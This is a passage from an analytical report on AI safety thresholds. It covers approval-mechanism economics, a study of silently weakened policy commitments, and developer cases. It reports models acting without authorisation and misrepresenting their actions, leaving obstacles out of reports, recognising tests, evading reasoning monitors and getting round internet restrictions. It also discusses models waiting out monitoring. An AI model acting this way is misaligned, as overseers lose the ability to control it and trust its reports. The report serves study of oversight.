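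Henry and Ottaviani also find a case for committing to a stricter threshold. A developer that stands to earn a great deal from approval may test too many unpromising candidates. An evaluator that counts the cost of testing as well as the benefits of approval can deter this by committing to a higher threshold than it would use without commitment. Their example is drug companies competing for a limited number of patients. An AI developer also has a lot to gain from approval, but most of its tests use computers and staff time rather than scarce patients, so the argument for strictness is weaker for AI.

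They also find that when testing or delay is costly enough, the one-request arrangement produces the most total value, even though it lets through the most bad candidates. But that total includes the developer's profit, and it includes harm to the public only if the evaluator's own payoff does. A developer that judges its own model may leave out much of that harm.

### When the developer can walk away

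Henry and Ottaviani allow only thresholds that don't depend on the path of the results. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) has much the same players and evidence, but lets the evaluator commit to any rule, including one that depends on the whole history of results.

If the developer could decline only at the start and then had to continue until the evaluator stopped the tests, a fixed threshold would still be best. The evaluator might have to set it lower to persuade the developer to take part, but would have no reason to change it later.

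If the developer can quit at any time, a fixed threshold is no longer best. Suppose the threshold is 94% and results have been poor, so that confidence has fallen to 33%. The developer is about to give up. If it does, the evaluator gets nothing. If the evaluator instead lowers the threshold to 92%, the developer will run more tests, and any approval that follows is still well above the 80% break-even point. The evaluator has lost nothing on candidates that reached 94% earlier and has gained a chance of a good approval from a candidate that would have disappeared. (This leaves out the evaluator's delay costs, as McClellan does in a similar example.)

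The best rule repeats this step continuously. Let *X* be the evidence so far and *M* the lowest level *X* has reached. The evaluator approves when

*X* ≥ *B*(*M*)

where *B* starts out flat and then falls as *M* falls. The threshold stays put until the developer would otherwise quit. It then drops by just enough to keep the developer testing, and drops again only when the evidence reaches a new low. Good results never raise it. If the evidence falls to a fixed lower limit, the evaluator lets the developer go.

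With the same figures as before, the best rule is roughly as follows.

| Lowest confidence so far | Approval threshold |
|---|---|
| 42% or higher | 97% |
| 35% | 95% |
| 27% | 90% |
| 25% | 88%, and testing ends if confidence falls any further |

The rule starts out stricter than the best fixed threshold of 94%, because the evaluator can relax it later. The developer wins approval about 35% of the time instead of 28%, and about 95% of approved candidates are safe instead of 94%. The evaluator's expected value rises by about a fifth. The developer does worse than under the fixed threshold, because the evaluator relaxes the rule only when the developer is about to leave.

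So a falling threshold doesn't have to produce more false passes overall, but it does make passes at lower thresholds less reliable. About 3% of the candidates that pass at the initial threshold are unsafe, compared with about 12% of those that pass at the lowest one. McClellan points out that projects approved after long testing should therefore turn out to be mistakes more often than those approved quickly. Someone who sees only the approval can't tell the two groups apart.

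This rule differs from an evaluator giving in under pressure because it depends on the test results, not on a rival's launch or an approaching release date, and the developer knows it from the start. It also never sets the threshold below the evaluator's break-even point. The threshold applies to all the evidence together, so the failures still count. A candidate that has fallen to 25% needs new results with a combined likelihood ratio of about 22 to reach 88%. A single pass on the standard test, with a likelihood ratio of 9, would only raise it to about 75%.

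Many approval systems implicitly lower the threshold after a failure. McClellan considers a drug company that fails one clinical trial and may run a second with the same pass mark. If the regulator judges the second trial on its own, the company needs less total evidence than before, because the second trial starts from a lower probability. In the example, going from 50% to 97% takes a likelihood ratio of about 32. A candidate that has fallen to 42% reaches only 96% with new results of the same strength. An evaluator that reruns a test with the same pass mark has therefore lowered its threshold. The drop is slight if the test is this demanding, but it can be much larger if the test is weaker.

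In 2018, after many failed trials of Alzheimer's drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed removing one of the criteria for success. McClellan reads this as an attempt to keep discouraged companies investing. The failed trials tested different drugs, so the case is closer to a series of new candidates from a poor pool than to repeated tests of one candidate. In an earlier version of the model, which covered this situation, the second developer should sometimes face a lower threshold than the first. The incentive argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the FDA chose the right criterion to remove.

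The falling threshold may also be easier to keep to than a fixed one. McClellan shows that the same outcome can arise in equilibrium even if the evaluator can't commit. This fails when the developer knows more about the candidate than the evaluator does.

In that case, the best rule can include a fast track. A developer that claims to be confident gets a low initial threshold, but the threshold jumps if the results fall to a set level. A developer that doubts its candidate expects to hit that level more often, so it has less reason to claim confidence. The FDA's accelerated programmes are similar in that a drug can lose its place after poor results. An evaluator of AI models could offer a shorter test to a developer that vouches for its model, then apply a stricter threshold if early results contradict the claim. This would work only if developers know more about their models' safety than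 the tests show.

All of this assumes that a developer can't release the candidate after quitting the tests. Where outside testing is voluntary, the developer often can. The evaluator then has to offer something better than immediate release without approval, which might require a threshold below its own break-even point. A falling threshold, though a good rule for an evaluator that controls release, may be a poor one for an outside tester that only gives advice.

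### Tests that a bad candidate can imitate

So far the candidate has been unable to influence its own results. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer that keeps a worker on probation. The worker knows whether he is good or bad. A good worker always makes an effort, while a bad one can slack or imitate the good one at a cost. At every moment the employer can hire the worker, fire him or continue the probation. If it continues, it bears a cost and chooses the test.

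The employer hires the worker after a pass, which can come only from effort, and fires the worker after a fail, which can come only from slacking. The employer also chooses how quickly each result would arrive. If the test is too strong, the bad worker will imitate the good one, and the results won't show which type the worker is.

Let *H* be the value of being hired to the bad worker, *F* the value of being fired, *V* the value of his current position and *c* the cost of imitation per week. If passes arrive at rate *p* and fails at rate *f*, he will keep slacking only if

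*p*(*H* − *V*) + *f*(*V* − *F*) ≤ *c*

The left-hand side is what the bad worker would gain by imitating, through a chance of passing and a lower risk of failing. The inequality limits how informative the test can be. Suppose *H* is 1, *F* is −1 and *c* is 0.2. When his prospects are middling (*V* = 0), a test that looks only for failures can find up to 0.2 a week. When he is close to being hired (*V* = 0.8), he has more to lose, and the limit falls to 0.11. A test that looks only for passes could then find up to 1 a week, since a pass would gain him little.

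Without commitment, the employer therefore tests either for failures alone or for passes alone, except at levels of confidence that stay the same when nothing happens. If it tests for failures, each week without one raises its confidence, but that phase can't end in hiring. As hiring came closer, the bad worker would have more reason to imitate the good one, and the employer would have to weaken the test until waiting was no longer worthwhile. For similar reasons, a phase of testing for passes can't end in firing.

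When probation is worth starting, the employer eventually hires only good workers and fires only bad ones, but takes longer to decide. If imitation is easy and probation is expensive, the employer decides immediately and risks a mistake.

A committed employer keeps the test constant even when it is nearly certain about the worker. Suppose a test can only find failures, at a rate of 0.2 a week. After 20 weeks without one, an employer that began at 50% will be about 98% confident that the worker is good. An employer that couldn't commit would be tempted to hire at that point. But if a bad worker could get hired just by going long enough without a failure, *V* would rise and imitation would become more attractive. The committed employer keeps *V* low and the test strong by not hiring, however long the worker goes without a failure. In another version of the commitment, the employer keeps looking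 for passes and refuses to fire a worker who is almost certainly bad.

This is the best argument here for not relaxing a test as confidence grows. It applies to models that may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. If a developer announces that it will stop monitoring a model after six clean months, a model able to plan ahead can wait until then to misbehave. But the result depends on a misaligned model giving something up when it imitates a good one, and nobody knows what it gives up by behaving well, if anything. If it gives up nothing, the limit on the test's strength is zero and this kind of testing can't work.

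The model also doesn't cover resubmission, because one failure ends the relationship. Under its rules, the early GPT-6.2 variant's failure on SecureBio's test would have led to permanent rejection.

### When candidates prepare for the test

Developers can also spend money to improve a test score without improving the model. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2023), in *Testing under information manipulation*, analyse a manager who wants to hire fit candidates and reject unfit ones. The manager commits to a pass mark. The candidate, who knows whether she is fit, sees the pass mark and decides how hard to prepare for a single noisy test. Preparation raises her score but not her fitness. In the working-paper version, preparation includes cherry-picking a sample.

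Suppose an unfit candidate would score 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and preparation would add 5 points. If the pass mark is 40, preparing raises her chance of passing from 50% to 69%. The gain is only 9 percentage points if the pass mark is 30, which she would probably reach without preparing, and only 4 if it is 60, which she would probably miss even if she prepared. She has most reason to prepare when the pass mark is close to her average score.

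To discourage her, the manager should therefore move the pass mark away from that region. If most candidates are fit, the manager would already choose a low pass mark and should commit to a lower one. If most are unfit, the manager would already choose a high pass mark and should commit to a higher one.

Fit candidates can also prepare, and the manager benefits when they do because fewer of them fail by mistake. If their preparation matters more than that of unfit candidates, both recommendations reverse, and the manager should be stricter when most candidates are fit and more lenient when most are unfit. Whenever the best commitment is the more lenient one, both the manager and the candidate gain from it.

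A developer with a safe model might prepare for a test by fixing formatting faults that made good answers look bad, while one with an unsafe model might train it on questions much like the test's. Both kinds of preparation raise the score, and an evaluator that doesn't know roughly how much of each is going on can't tell from this theory whether to raise or lower its threshold. The theory does undermine the common assumption that a stricter threshold is always the right answer to gaming.

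### The right to challenge a failure

*Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2024) comes closest to modeling a formal right to a rerun. Authors choose how much effort to put into a paper, which affects its chance of being good, and they can tell whether it is good. A journal sees only a noisy signal of quality and accepts papers above a threshold. An author whose paper fails can pay to challenge the decision. The journal then gets a fresh evaluation of the paper and ignores the first.

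An author will challenge if the chance of success is at least the cost of challenging divided by the value of publication. Suppose a good paper passes one evaluation 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time.

| Challenges | Who uses them | Good papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | Nobody | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Cost 0.4 | Authors of good papers | 96% | 30% | 3.2 |
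| Free | Everybody | 96% | 51% | 1.9 |

Free reruns weaken the evidence from a pass, as in the earlier calculations. When a rerun costs 0.4, having the option strengthens that evidence, because only authors with good papers find a rerun worthwhile. It also makes effort more rewarding, since the gap between an author's expected payoff from a good paper and from a weak one grows from 0.50 to 0.58, after subtracting the cost of reruns. With free reruns the gap shrinks to 0.45, and authors put in less work.

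In Mu's model, the journal also raises its threshold once it allows challenges, because it has room for a limited number of papers and would otherwise accept too many. An evaluator of AI models has no such limit on approvals, so this part of the result doesn't apply.

The screening effect could carry over, but two conditions would be hard to meet. First, reruns must be expensive. Rerunning most tests costs a developer almost nothing compared with the value of a release, which puts this case in the bottom row of the table, although an evaluator could add a fee or a fixed delay to each rerun. Second, the developer must know whether its model is safe. Authors may well understand their papers better than referees do, but developers run safety tests partly because they don't know the result in advance. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will also accept the fee or delay and rerun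 the test.

### Matching the models to AI tests

The five models give different advice largely because they make different assumptions.

| Model | Who pays | Who can walk away | Which failures the evaluator sees | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and Ottaviani | Developer pays for tests | Developer, at any time | All results | Nothing about the candidate |
| McClellan | Mostly the developer | Developer, at any time | All results | Nothing about the candidate |
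| Cetemen and Dilmé | Evaluator pays for probation, bad candidate pays to imitate | Evaluator, at any time | The first one, which ends the process | Behaviour, but not type |
| Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun | Candidate pays to prepare | Nobody, as there is one test | The result of the only test | The score, but not fitness |
| Mu | Author pays for a challenge | Author, after a rejection | The first rejection, which it then ignores | Effort before submission, but not the finished paper |

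The first two models fit a regulator whose approval is required for release and who receives every result from tests the developer pays for. Few AI tests work like this today. When a developer runs its own tests privately and reports only the ones it likes, the evaluator can't calculate the lowest point the evidence has reached, so it can't apply McClellan's rule. A developer that judges its own models sees all the results, but it doesn't have to keep anyone else from quitting, so Wald's fixed limits are best again.

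Cetemen and Dilmé's probation resembles a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users and monitors it before making it widely available. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun's single test is more like a benchmark with a published pass mark that developers can train for. Mu's challenge resembles a developer's request that an outside tester repeat a failed evaluation on the same model.

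None of the five covers the most common response to a failed AI test, which is to alter the model and submit it again. In each of them, the candidate's quality is settled before testing begins. A repair changes that quality by an unknown amount, so an evaluator can't simply apply the old evidence to the repaired model. It can't discard that evidence either, because the repair may only have hidden the fault. To extend McClellan's rule to repaired models, an evaluator would have to decide in advance how much of the earlier failure still counts after each kind of repair, which requires an estimate of how often such repairs fix the fault. The evaluator would also have to consider that lowering the threshold after each failure, which encourages a developer to keep testing a fixed candidate, could encourage a careless first submission when the developer can still change the model.

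## Have AI developers kept to the thresholds they announced?

In theory, an evaluator is most tempted to lower its threshold when a model falls just short and delay is expensive. Developers have published thresholds since 2023, so their conduct can now be compared with that prediction. Each comparison requires knowing what the developer had fixed in advance, what the test showed, what changed afterwards and who decided. Lowering a threshold after a model fails fits the prediction, but dropping a commitment before any model has been tested against it is a different case, although the developer may have expected a failure.

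### If-then commitments

Most published thresholds are part of what *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model gains a specified dangerous capability, the developer must delay its release or stop development until specified protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would first have to make that help very hard to get. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about when a model will have the capability.

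Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that, of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

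A developer can lower the pass threshold in an if-then commitment by raising the capability level that triggers protections or by accepting weaker protections at that level.

### What changes when a policy is revised?

The broadest evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of these policies. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' policies and each developer's own account of every revision. Some developers published a list of changes and some a prose announcement, while Anthropic often published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Seven developers had released at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of their policies.

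Zhu classified each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strongly the policy bound them, what they had to disclose, or what would follow from a result. Commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened.

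Zhu then classified a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its general type but didn't give the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account named neither the commitment nor its type.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent |
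|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 27 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
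| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

Across the eight revisions with an account of what changed, developers announced 140 of 392 material changes, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. Zhu's headline figure of 64% undisclosed combines the last two groups. The 30% that went unmentioned is a safer estimate of the changes readers had no way of noticing, because a reader given a partial announcement, such as that safeguard requirements became "less prescriptive", at least knows where to look. The figures also depend on how finely a policy is divided. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the 64% fell to 49% and the 30% fell to 20%.

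Longer accounts were not much more informative. The share of undisclosed changes fell more clearly with the number of separate items listed than with word count, although eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship well. Zhu also traced Anthropic's revision from 3.0 to 3.1, which had a redline. The redline showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries left two of them undisclosed.

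Most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Zhu counts 230 of 306, or 75%, across all twelve revisions. This excludes 173 new commitments, many of them in Meta's second version. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a policy falls to just under half. Neither figure measures how safe the policies are, because removing one commitment to pause may matter more than adding twenty commitments to report.

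Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. They left 70% of weakenings wholly or partly unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once mentioned progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later version refers only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without the number or the dates, outsiders will find it much harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

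The coding is the weakest part of the study. An AI system built on Claude, Anthropic's model, made the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Three repeat runs agreed well with one another but less well with Zhu on how fully developers had announced each change. Zhu then rechecked 249 disputed rows, had new instances of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements. These two steps reclassified 84 changes from silent to partially announced.

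As a last check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement was weaker on whether changes were announced, partially announced or silent, which was harder to judge. They scored 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their codes put the share of undisclosed changes in the sample at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The broad result therefore holds for all three sets of codes, but the exact percentages vary.

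Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and Zhu also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. The AI coders all came from one model family, so they may share mistakes. Anthropic made those models, and its own policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes.

A bigger gap for the question of lowered thresholds is that Zhu recorded what changed but not which tests came before the change. A developer might weaken a commitment because a model failed, because a rival moved ahead or because the old wording made no sense, and all three would look the same in the table.

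### Anthropic's early revisions

The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. Anthropic disclosed in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Version 2.0, released the same day, extended the interval to six months so that evaluators would have more time to draw out a model's full abilities.

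Anthropic missed its own deadline by three days and then relaxed it. Its explanation is believable, since a hurried test can easily miss a capability, and the delay was trivial. Anthropic also made both the lapse and the change public. But it made the change soon after the deadline had become inconvenient, and it set the new deadline itself.

A more serious case came in May 2025. The third level of protections in Anthropic's policy, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), includes a standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. On 14 May, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 protections.

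Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that a policy cannot work if the developer lowers the standard at the last minute to meet it. That is the right concern, but the public evidence does not prove that this happened. Anthropic did not report having failed the old standard. It had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 needed the protections, but applied them because it could not rule that out. The edit made little difference to the release if Anthropic's security would have met the old wording, but otherwise Anthropic lowered a threshold eight days before it first applied. Assessing its security against both versions would show which is true.

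According to Zhu, Anthropic published a redline of version 2.2, so anyone could see the edit. This let critics object, but it did not restore the old standard.

### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its policy to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. It replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic would replace the old structure with published plans for future safeguards and published reports on the risks of its models.

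This was Anthropic's largest revision, and the company published no marked-up copy showing the edits. Of the 60 existing commitments that Zhu found materially changed, 56 were weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening promises that bound it alone, but did not list the individual changes. It did not mention removing a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need more than baseline protection. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without a note connecting the two. Anthropic has since withdrawn three earlier versions of that document, so outsiders cannot check its list of changes.

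Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause without ever having publicly invoked it, and it cited no failed test when it did so. As far as the public record shows, the pledge had never required the company to pause.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that safety is "a collective action problem", a phrase Anterola and colleagues quote. The overall risk depends on several developers, so if the most careful one stops and the others carry on, less careful companies may take the lead. The argument assumes that the others would carry on and that a pause would not pressure them to follow. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, as Rai reports. Their call is consistent with the view that a slowdown works better when everyone takes part, but it also suggests that rivals may be more willing to slow down than the argument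 assumes.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the revision. He argued, among other things, that developers are less willing to declare that a model has reached a threshold when the consequences are costly. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability would do 10 units of harm if nobody acted, and a pause would prevent all of it but cost the developer 8 units. A developer that weighs harm and cost equally will pause only if it is more than 80% confident that the model has the capability. If the consequence is instead extra monitoring, which prevents 4 units of harm and costs 0.4, the developer will act if it is more than 10% confident.

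| Confidence that the model has the capability | Harm prevented, on average, by the pause rule | Harm prevented, on average, by the monitoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0, because the developer does not declare | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 3.6 |

The milder rule does better when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with dangerous capabilities, but much worse once the danger is fairly certain. Karnofsky's point is therefore a good reason to attach mild consequences to early warning signs, but a weaker reason to remove the severe consequence at the top of the scale, since a developer could have both. If a developer is reluctant to make a declaration that would bring it severe consequences, someone else could also make the declaration instead.

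Critics reply that a promise is not a commitment if the developer can rewrite it. Taken literally, this objection also applies to every earlier version, because Anthropic could always have revised them. By that reasoning, version 3.0 only showed how little the pledge had ever guaranteed. A promise that can be rewritten can still constrain a developer somewhat if breaking it damages the developer's reputation. Staff, customers and governments may have relied on the pledge, and Anthropic must have expected some of them to object. But the pledge was meant for a time when pausing would be extremely expensive, and Anthropic dropped it before facing that expense.

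The timing can be read in Anthropic's favour, because it is fairest to correct a rule before anyone knows whose result the change will affect. But a developer can often guess its own result, because it sees the scores of each new model and knows how its safeguards are progressing. It may know a year ahead that it is likely to reach a threshold without the required protections. Changing the rule at that point has the same effect on the release as changing it after the threshold is reached, and it avoids the embarrassment of a public failure.

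### Developers without a threshold

Anterola and colleagues compare the three leading developers' policies and find that Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it has none to keep to. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described the danger but said that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in version 3.0 without settling either. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability, but no result obliges it to do anything.

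OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

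In April 2026, therefore, OpenAI and Anthropic could have tested equally capable models and had different obligations. OpenAI would have broken a published rule by releasing a model that reached High without safeguards. Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to impose the same safeguards, stricter ones or none. A developer with fewer thresholds has fewer to lower, so a record of keeping them is, by itself, weak evidence of caution.

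OpenAI has declared its own thresholds crossed several times. It assessed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical threats. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card passages in thezvi's review. OpenAI tightened access to the versions that refuse fewer hacking requests and expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The declarations led to stronger safeguards and not to a halt, which fits Karnofsky's argument. They also show that a developer will sometimes make an unwelcome declaration when its policy clearly defines the threshold.

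Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on harm instead of ability. It applies when a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues describe expected harm as a product:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

They multiply the result by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model, which is 1 for public access through an online service. As an example with invented figures, suppose public access to a model would add $20 billion of harm a year, the factor for restricting the model to trusted users is 0.05, and "severe" means $5 billion. The restricted release would add $1 billion, so the model would exceed the threshold with public access but not with restricted access. This adjustment is sensible because restricting access can reduce harm, but it also lets a developer pass a model by being optimistic about its access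 controls.

The threshold also depends on the choice of baseline. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If "severe" meant adding 1% to the total, the threshold could be anywhere between $1 billion and $10 billion. A developer could move a model across the threshold by choosing a different estimate, without changing its policy.

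### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In its current framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI says it may lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

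OpenAI wrote the clause before any failure, so using it would not break an announced rule. The same is true of McClellan's falling threshold, but that threshold changes with evidence about the candidate. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release, which is no evidence that OpenAI's own model is safe.

The argument for the clause is that only added harm should count. Suppose there would be 100 serious attacks a year without AI, and one developer's unguarded model raises the number to 140. A second, similar model might raise it only to 145, because most attackers already have what they need. The second developer can truthfully say that its release adds only 5 attacks. But a third and a fourth developer can say the same, and each release looks nearly harmless compared with a world that earlier releases have already made worse. Anterola and colleagues warn of this kind of race to the bottom,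 in which one company's weaker trigger pressures the rest to match it.

OpenAI's four conditions limit the damage if it follows them. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is especially useful because it lets outsiders know that the threshold has changed. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's system is high-risk, whether the safeguards are comparable and whether the total risk has meaningfully increased. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also makes restraint depend on competitors, so a release by either company can now give the other a reason to relax its own commitments.

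### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

The clearest public example of a failed model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company maintains a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but OpenAI had not published a number for that bar. The adjustment clause did not apply, because it concerns safeguards against dangerous capabilities, and GPT-6.1 fell short in how it behaved.

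Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the model took actions and used outside tools without asking the user for authorisation, and misrepresented what it had done. OpenAI had, however, largely fixed the model's tendency to be lazy. The two results may be connected, because a model trained to persist with a task has more opportunities to go beyond what the user wanted. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said.

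As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI kept to its threshold in this case, even though the timing was bad. It made the announcement on the eve of its developer conference, and Anthropic launched a new model the same day. OpenAI's model was due to go into both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

But releasing a model that exceeded its authority would also have been risky for the company that week. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models after another agent got round its internet restrictions. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI may have withheld the model because of its threshold, or because the public was watching for this fault.

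The delay was also fairly short, and a threshold is much easier to keep when a replacement is nearly ready. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing it was shelving GPT-6.1. The earlier model was due in October, so users waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned.

OpenAI has not released GPT-6.1 to the public. It planned to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6, Asianet Newsable reported. OpenAI has since resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg. If GPT-6.2 was built on the GPT-6.1 base, it is a repaired version of a candidate that failed, and training may have hidden the fault despite the good results. That risk is smaller if GPT-6.2 was built on a different base.

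OpenAI said it compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the last model it had released. It had described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.2 matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so it seems to have avoided at least some of the problems that held GPT-6.1 back. The exception was that GPT-6.2 tended to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover this fault in a section on "Blocker Deception", so the company released the model knowing about it.

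OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 but released GPT-6.2, which had a similar fault. It may have decided that one regression was acceptable but two were not. Because OpenAI didn't publish a threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the one that GPT-6.1 missed.

A standard based on the previous model can also loosen over time, which a fixed limit would prevent. Suppose GPT-6 Astra leaves out a known obstacle in 5% of its reports, and OpenAI accepts any successor whose rate is no more than a tenth higher than its predecessor's. After five releases, the rate could reach 8%. A test of 500 reports could not reliably detect any single step, since the first would add only two or three reports with an omission.

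A new model that scores the same as an older one may not have met the same standard. Thezvi argues that alignment tests become more misleading as models improve, so a new model that only matches the old one's score is doing worse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If GPT-6.2 Astra behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, it would need a higher score than GPT-6 Astra to justify the same confidence.

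### Do thresholds fall after failures?

The developer itself made the final decision in each of these cases. They differ in whether anything had failed first.

| Case | Fixed in advance | Test result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing interval, 2024 | Tests at least every three months | One set finished three days late | Anthropic extended the interval to six months |
| Anthropic's security standard, 2025 | Protection of the weights, including from insiders | No reported failure | Anthropic narrowed it eight days before it first applied |
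| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | A pause if protections were inadequate | Never publicly invoked | Anthropic gave up the unconditional pledge |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A bar with no published number | Worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety tests | OpenAI shelved the model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | A bar with no published number | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, worse on one | OpenAI released the model |

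Only the first row clearly shows a developer missing its own standard and then relaxing it, and that standard was a testing schedule. Only one model is publicly known to have failed a release decision, and its developer did not lower the threshold. On this evidence, the narrow form of the prediction is unproven. The evidence better supports a looser version, that developers have tended to weaken commitments they expected to become burdensome, whether soon or later.

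Developers who look ahead would produce that pattern. A company that would lower its threshold after a failure has good reason to lower it beforehand, when the change attracts less criticism. The publicly known cases are also a biased sample. Outsiders can compare two versions of a published policy, and a developer that shelves a model has reason to say so, because the decision makes it look careful. But if a model fails a private test and the developer lowers an unpublished threshold to release it, outsiders will not know that the threshold changed.

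Several other explanations remain possible. The first policies dealt with models that did not yet exist, so some of their rules were probably bad and deserved to be dropped. Competition may also have made delay more damaging for every developer at once, whether or not a model had failed a test. That would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both came to make their restraint depend on what rivals do. Developers may also have promised too much at the start, when a strict promise brought good publicity and required no sacrifice. In that case, their standards may not have fallen, since they may never have intended to apply the published ones.

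The dates of the changes would help separate these explanations. If the early rules were just badly drafted, developers should have weakened distant commitments about as often as those about to affect a release. If developers weakened the rules to avoid delaying releases, the changes should cluster just before launches and around thresholds that the next model was close to reaching. Zhu's list of 230 weakened commitments would be a good place to start, but someone would have to match each one with the developer's test results at the time, and most of those are private.

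## Which statistical rules keep false passes rare under repeated testing?

A developer that never lowers its threshold can still pass an unsafe model by testing often enough. Medical statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because researchers like to look at a trial's results while patients are still joining it. The rules they developed apply fairly well to AI tests if the evaluator chooses them before testing starts.

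### Checking until the result looks good

In a conventional statistical test, researchers fix the amount of data in advance. At the usual 5% level, a drug that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. If researchers instead check after every batch of patients and stop at the first significant result, which is called *optional stopping*, the chance is higher because each check could produce a false positive.

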